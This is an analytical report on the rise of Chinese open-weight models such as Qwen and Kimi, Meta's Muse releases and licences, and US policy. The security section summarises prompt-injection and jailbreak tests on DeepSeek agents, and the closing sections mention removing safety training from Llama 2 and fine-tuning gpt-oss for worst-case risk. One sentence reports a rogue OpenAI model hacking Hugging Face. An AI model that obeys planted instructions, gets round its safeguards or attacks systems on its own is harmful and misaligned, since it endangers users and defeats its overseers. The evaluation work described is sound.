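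The same report, as quoted by Constellation Research, counts 151,448 Qwen derivatives, 4.7 times as many as Llama's, and 82,506 for Google. Developers added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day throughout the first seven months of 2026. This steady rate suggests that building on Qwen had become routine and did not depend on launch excitement. By the end of November the count had passed 170,000, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026).

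Chinese labs also had advantages that did not depend on Meta's absence. In early 2026 Lambert wrote on Interconnects that the main reason for their models' success was that "they're the smartest open models available". He cited Cursor, an American maker of coding tools, which built its Composer model on a large Chinese one. The ATOM memo adds that Qwen's strength in mathematics and code made it the usual choice for a popular line of research, training models on problems with checkable answers. It also notes that Chinese labs used simpler licences than Meta did.

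*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, emphasises Chinese strategy and prices. Most Chinese labs publish their weights and charge far less than foreign competitors for their best products. Wide adoption helps them improve their models, which brings more adoption. Chinese labs could therefore have gained even if Meta had kept releasing open models. Meta's pause may also have done more damage than the missing models alone, because a company that stops releasing models loses the adoption that helps it improve them.

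### The small models Meta stopped renewing

The claim that Meta left a gap is strongest for small models. Most downloads that Lambert and Brand track are of models with under 10 billion parameters, and Llama 4 had none that small. Scout, the smallest Llama 4 model, is far too big for an ordinary laptop. In the same month that Meta released Llama 4, Alibaba released Qwen3, whose models start at 0.6 billion parameters. By February 2026, six small Qwen3 models were getting about as many downloads as OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral and three Chinese labs combined.

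Small Llama models were still popular in May 2026. The conversational version of Llama 3.1 8B, released almost two years earlier, was the most downloaded model with 7 to 9 billion parameters, at 152.4 million downloads. Neither Llama 4 model was in the top ten for its size. A good small successor would probably have kept many of the small Llamas' users, and the strong uptake of OpenAI's gpt-oss and Nvidia's Nemotron suggests that developers were still willing to adopt new American models.

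Meta did leave a gap in model sizes for Qwen to fill, but the gap opened with Llama 4, several months before Zuckerberg's letter and a year before Muse Spark. Meta was still committed to openness when it chose which sizes to build.

Download counts are also least reliable for small models, because automated systems fetch them so often. In Hugging Face's August data, models under 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads where the size is known, and those above 70 billion for 3% of downloads in 2026, according to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026*. A national lead in downloads is therefore weak evidence of which large models companies rely on for difficult work.

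### What scientists use

Model use can also be measured from published research, without relying on download counts. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million scientific articles for the names of language models, then used trained classifiers to separate papers that used a model from those that only mentioned one. About 157,000 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 had used one. Dunivin looked separately at papers that used a single model family, since a paper comparing many models may include one just for completeness.

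Llama's share of these single-family papers fell from a peak of 12.0% in 2025 to 8.6% in the first half of 2026, while Qwen's reached 22.0%. Even if Qwen had gained all the share Llama lost, that would explain only 3.4 of its 22 points. OpenAI's GPT models lost far more, falling from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in 2026. Dunivin's data cannot show whether individual researchers switched models, but these proportions suggest that Qwen grew mostly by taking share from closed models or attracting researchers new to the field.

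The shift was also much stronger in China than elsewhere. Dunivin estimated the shares for 2026 after adjusting for research field and publication date:

| Papers | Chinese open model | Other open model |
|---|---|---|
| First or last author at a Chinese institution | 37.1% | 15.0% |
| No observed link to China | 9.2% | 18.5% |

Researchers without a link to China, the people most likely to have used a new Llama, were therefore still twice as likely to choose a non-Chinese open model as a Chinese one. Their use of Chinese models was growing, though, from 0.3% in 2023. For researchers in China, language, price and local support may all have favoured Qwen whatever Meta did, but Dunivin could not separate these motives.

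The 9.2% may be too low. Dunivin could identify an author's country for only about 40% of the 2026 papers that used Qwen, compared with 82% of papers that used closed models, and had to exclude the rest from this comparison. Publication also takes time, so many papers from early 2026 reflect choices made in 2025 or before. They can show the effects of Llama 4 and its competitors, but hardly any of Meta's decision to close Muse Spark.

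## What American open models amount to now

Meta resumed releasing open-weight models on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer. It has 30 billion parameters, well above the sizes that account for most downloads. According to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026), the model is Meta's first under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that puts almost no limits on commercial use or derivatives. Its compressed weights take up about 18 gigabytes, which a high-end laptop can hold.

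Glimmer was a competitive small model, but Alibaba already had a better one in the slightly smaller Qwen3.6 27B. On the version of the Intelligence Index in use that August, Glimmer scored 35 and Qwen3.6 scored 38, while Google's similarly sized Gemma 4 31B scored 30 and Llama 4 Maverick scored 14. Glimmer was also less likely to decline a factual question it could not answer correctly. It gave a wrong answer to 82% of such questions, against 49% for Qwen3.6.

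### The August letter

On the same day, Zuckerberg published a 14-page letter, "The Future is for Everyone". According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he argued that the biggest risk from AI is that one entity gains too much control over it, and that spreading the technology widely protects against this. He also promised that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them. Fortune (2026) reported that critics called the letter fantastical.

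In the letter, Zuckerberg also wrote that American labs face restrictions on training data that foreign labs do not, and that policy must reduce this friction if American open models are to lead. He asked the US government to rethink its approach to distillation, and said that restricting access to foreign open models would not be an effective solution, Reuters reported. The request on distillation put Meta at odds with OpenAI and Anthropic, which, as Ars Technica pointed out, have lobbied for help against large-scale distillation of their models. Meta has its own interest in distillation policy because it distils other companies' open models.

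Zuckerberg's argument about concentrated power applies most strongly to the most capable models, which Meta keeps closed. On 12 October it announced two closed models, Wonder and Wonder Full, which it said rivalled the best versions of ChatGPT and Claude, according to The Straits Times' *Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026). Three days later it released the weights of a weaker model, Muse Spark Open. Wang said Meta would not open its strongest models but would keep releasing good open ones, according to IT之家's *Meta首席AI官汪滔：不会开源最强模型，但会继续发布优秀开源模型* (2026).

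How much this policy undercuts the letter depends on how long outsiders have to wait. Muse Spark Open is a version of Muse Spark 1.2, as the title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms. Artificial Analysis (2026) reviewed the closed version on 5 August, so the wait was only about ten weeks. But Meta has not committed to a schedule. When it launched Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it would not say whether it would open the weights, according to Constantin's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). In November it launched Muse Ember, its smallest Muse model, which TrustList's software directory entry *Muse Ember* (2026) lists as proprietary. Meta therefore keeps some cheap, small models closed as well as its best ones.

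### Muse Spark Open

Muse Spark Open has 816 billion total and 42 billion active parameters, about twice the total size of the largest Llama 3.1. Meta says in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that two Apple Mac Studios with 512 gigabytes of memory each can run it. Most users will probably rent it from one of the hosting companies that offered it from the first day.

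Aleinikov (2026), in *Muse Spark Open vs GLM 5.3 vs Kimi K3*, compiled Artificial Analysis's measurements of the model and two leading Chinese ones, GLM-5.3 from Z.ai and Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI:

| Measure (October 2026) | Muse Spark Open | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 39 | 45 | 44 |
| Cost per task in the index | $0.84 | $2.01 | $2.00 |
| Output speed (tokens per second) | 102 | 67 | 43 |

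Meta's model is less capable but much cheaper to use. It costs almost the same per token as GLM-5.3 but writes about half as many tokens. Cost per task makes it look slightly cheaper than it is, because a failed attempt counts the same as a successful one. In Meta's own tests, it beat both Chinese models at using software tools and lost to both at coding. Z.ai and Moonshot report higher scores on one of those coding tests than Meta measured for them, so Meta's model may trail them at coding by more than Meta's figures show.

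Scores from earlier in 2026 are on a different scale. Muse Spark 1.2 scored 57 in August, and its open version scored 39 in October. Meta gave the open version extra safety training, but *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) attributes only one point of the drop to that training, so nearly all of it must come from changes to the index.

The fairest comparison is with other models measured that month. When Meta released Muse Spark Open, Artificial Analysis (2026) had just named Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL the leading American open-weight model, with a score of 26. The American deficit against GLM-5.3 therefore shrank from 19 points to 6 in a day. Lambert more cautiously estimates that the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell by roughly half. He also counted more than 20 Chinese open models ahead of every Western one, leaving aside Muse Spark Open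 and Beam, the first model from the American start-up Reflection.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro soon threatened this improvement. It entered the index on 23 October in fourth place among all models, open and closed, and Artificial Analysis said it would lead the open ones.

### Who may use it freely

Meta wrote a new licence for Muse Spark Open, the Muse Model License, instead of using Glimmer's Apache licence. Meta says the new licence's "limited commercial terms" let many developers use the model for free. According to Lambert, companies may use the model for internal research and applications. Companies that put it in a product must display a notice that they built with it, and everyone must follow an acceptable use policy, as with Llama.

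The main new restriction is a revenue threshold of $20 million, which Lambert and Aleinikov describe differently. Lambert writes that a company deploying the model needs a separate licence from Meta if its entire business makes more than $20 million a month. Aleinikov writes that the threshold applies to businesses that sell access to the model. A retailer with $300 million in annual sales that wants to put the model in its shopping app would therefore need Meta's permission on Lambert's description but not on Aleinikov's. Lambert writes that such clauses are meant to get a share of the revenue when other companies resell a model, which fits Aleinikov's version.

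By either description, the threshold affects far smaller companies than Llama's limit of 700 million monthly users did. But Chinese labs are no longer uniformly more generous. Kimi K3 has a similar $20 million threshold, while GLM-5.3 is close to unrestricted for companies with less than $10 billion in revenue, according to Aleinikov.

Lambert thinks the licence is what's most likely to hold the model back. Its conditions extend to the model's outputs and derivatives, so developers cannot be sure when they may train another model on those outputs. He also expects many people to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only flagrant violations. He is probably right about hobbyists and small start-ups, but a large company's lawyers are less likely to accept that risk, and the company could choose GLM-5.3 instead.

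### The other American suppliers

While Meta was absent, other American organisations released open models. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 under Apache 2.0, in two sizes with about 117 billion and 21 billion total parameters. Both have few active parameters, so they run quickly on modest hardware. OpenAI and Google still rely on income from closed models, and Google's open Gemma models are small and do not compete with its best paid ones.

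Nvidia has a more durable motive for releasing open models. It sells the chips on which most models run, so a good free model increases demand for its main product. Meta's 2024 case for openness rested on a similar calculation, but Nvidia would have to change its business much more than Meta did for that calculation to fail. Nvidia also releases much of the training data for its Nemotron models, along with the methods used to build them.

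The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit, is the most open American developer. For its Olmo 3 models of November 2025, which have up to 32 billion parameters, it published the weights, training data, code and intermediate versions saved during training. That comes close to the strict definition of open source, which Llama never met. Researchers can check whether a test question was in Olmo's training data, or retrain the model without particular documents.

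Start-ups have supplied larger models. Arcee, a company of about 30 people, trained the 400-billion-parameter Trinity Large as part of a programme that cost about $20 million, TechCrunch reported in January 2026. Meta, by comparison, planned to spend up to $145 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to Reuters. Trinity Large was clearly weaker than the best Chinese models, but it was about as big as the largest Llama 3.1 model.

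Amazon introduced Ergo, an open-weight model, on 1 December 2026 and presented it as an American alternative to Chinese models. The Rundown AI (December 2026), in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*, reported that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's coding test. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%, at ten times the cost. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests.

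Developers have eagerly adopted some of these models. Raw download totals favour small models, so Lambert and Brand also compare each model's downloads with those of similarly sized models at the same age. On this measure, gpt-oss 120B and Nemotron 3 Super did far better than typical models of their size, though that doesn't mean either came near Qwen overall.

Lambert reports that this pattern holds more generally, with Western open models getting far more adoption than Chinese models with similar performance for their size, even though the Chinese models usually come out first. If so, an American model has to be good enough and come in the size people want to find users, but it does not have to beat the best Chinese model.

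### Why the country of origin might matter

People can already download excellent Chinese models, so someone who wants more American ones has to explain what those models would add.

Lower cost is the weakest argument for American open models, because a company gets most of the savings from any open model. Open models usually cost less than the leading closed ones, and Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* attributes Meta's return partly to the rising cost of running AI and to firms' wish to control their models. But a company can also run Kimi K3, a Chinese model, on an American server without sending its data to China.

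Researchers have a better argument, because their results can depend on undisclosed features of the model they study. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) reports that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on a standard test after training on mathematics problems with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. Random rewards did little for Llama or Olmo models. Anyone who tested a new training method only on Qwen could have credited the method with a gain that nearly meaningless rewards also produced. To catch such errors, researchers need several independent model families, including some with public training data. The families need not all be American, but two American ones, Olmo and Nemotron, are among the most open.

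Some official evidence supports the security argument. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. One test covered agents, models that carry out tasks using other software. An attacker can hide instructions in something an agent reads, such as an email. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those built on the American frontier models. When testers used a common trick to get around the safety training, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models.

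These large differences are a poor guide to choosing between Chinese and American open models in late 2026. Three of the four American models were closed, and DeepSeek has since replaced its tested models. Weak resistance to attack may also come from hurried safety training, which can happen in any country. The censorship finding is more specific to China, because Chinese law restricts what a model may tell the public.

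Users who have the weights can correct some of this themselves. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions on subjects the Chinese government censors. It reported that the retrained model, R1 1776, reasoned about as well as the original. But retraining works best on faults the user knows about, and hidden behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances is much harder to rule out.

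An American firm that built on Kimi K3 could keep running it if Moonshot closed its next model or Beijing forbade the release, but it would have no successor to move to, like Llama's users after April 2025. American suppliers could also stop releasing open models, so a developer gains more from having several independent suppliers than from having an American one. By that standard, American open models are in a better position than in 2024, even though the best of them ranks lower against its Chinese rivals than Llama 3.1 did.

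Some users also need a model that nobody else can restrict. Reuters reported that after a rogue OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face in 2026, Hugging Face defended itself with a Chinese open-weight model because the closed American models have limits on cybersecurity use. A capable enough American open model would have worked just as well.

### The case for keeping the strongest weights closed

Developers cannot take back open weights, which protects users but also makes a mistaken release permanent. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) argued that some future models may be too dangerous to open for this reason. A company that finds a dangerous ability in a closed model can add safeguards or withdraw the model. The paper suggested getting some of the benefits of openness in other ways, such as giving selected researchers deeper access.

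Safety training is a weak substitute for control over a model, because people who have the weights can remove it. Gade and colleagues removed most of it from a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200 (*BadLlama*, 2023). Meta's extra safety training for Muse Spark Open therefore protects mainly against people who use the model without modifying it. Meta says that the model met its framework's thresholds for release, and recommends that developers add their own safeguards, which a malicious user would not do. The open release is in tension with Wang's explanation in the spring that Meta could not safely contain the biological risks of the first Muse Spark if it released that model openly.

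OpenAI tested this problem more directly before releasing gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues (2025) retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. Even then, it did worse than OpenAI's closed o3, which was below the company's threshold for high risk. It added a little to what people could already do in biology with existing open models. Other developers could use the same test, since it measures what an attacker could build from the weights.

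The case for keeping a model closed is strongest when the model is well ahead of anything people can already download. Opening Wonder Full might give attackers an ability they lack. Muse Spark Open scored below several Chinese models that were already public, so withholding it would probably have prevented little harm. Meta's policy of opening its second-best models is defensible on these grounds, whatever the company's commercial motives. It also means American open models will, by design, stay behind the best closed ones.

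### What the US government has done

Official policy has favoured open models since July 2025, when the White House's AI Action Plan called for "leading open models founded on American values". The plan left developers to decide whether to release their models openly. It proposed making it easier for start-ups and academics to get computing power, and asked CAISI to test Chinese models for censorship. The following month the National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to Ai2 to build open models for science. That is a large sum for a nonprofit, but about a thousandth of what Meta plans to spend on infrastructure in 2026.

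In August 2026 the administration told developers that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests, according to two sources cited by Reuters. This spares the makers of open models some delay. It also means that a serious problem a test would have caught may be found only after release, when an open-weight model, unlike a closed one, can no longer be withdrawn.

Other measures may help American open models by slowing their Chinese competitors. The Next Web reported that in September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Since 19 November the US has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* by the law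 firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026). Chinese labs had used such centres abroad to train on Nvidia chips without importing them.

Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). This would make it easier for American labs to catch up, but it would not improve their models, and American companies that build on Kimi would wait longer for the next version.
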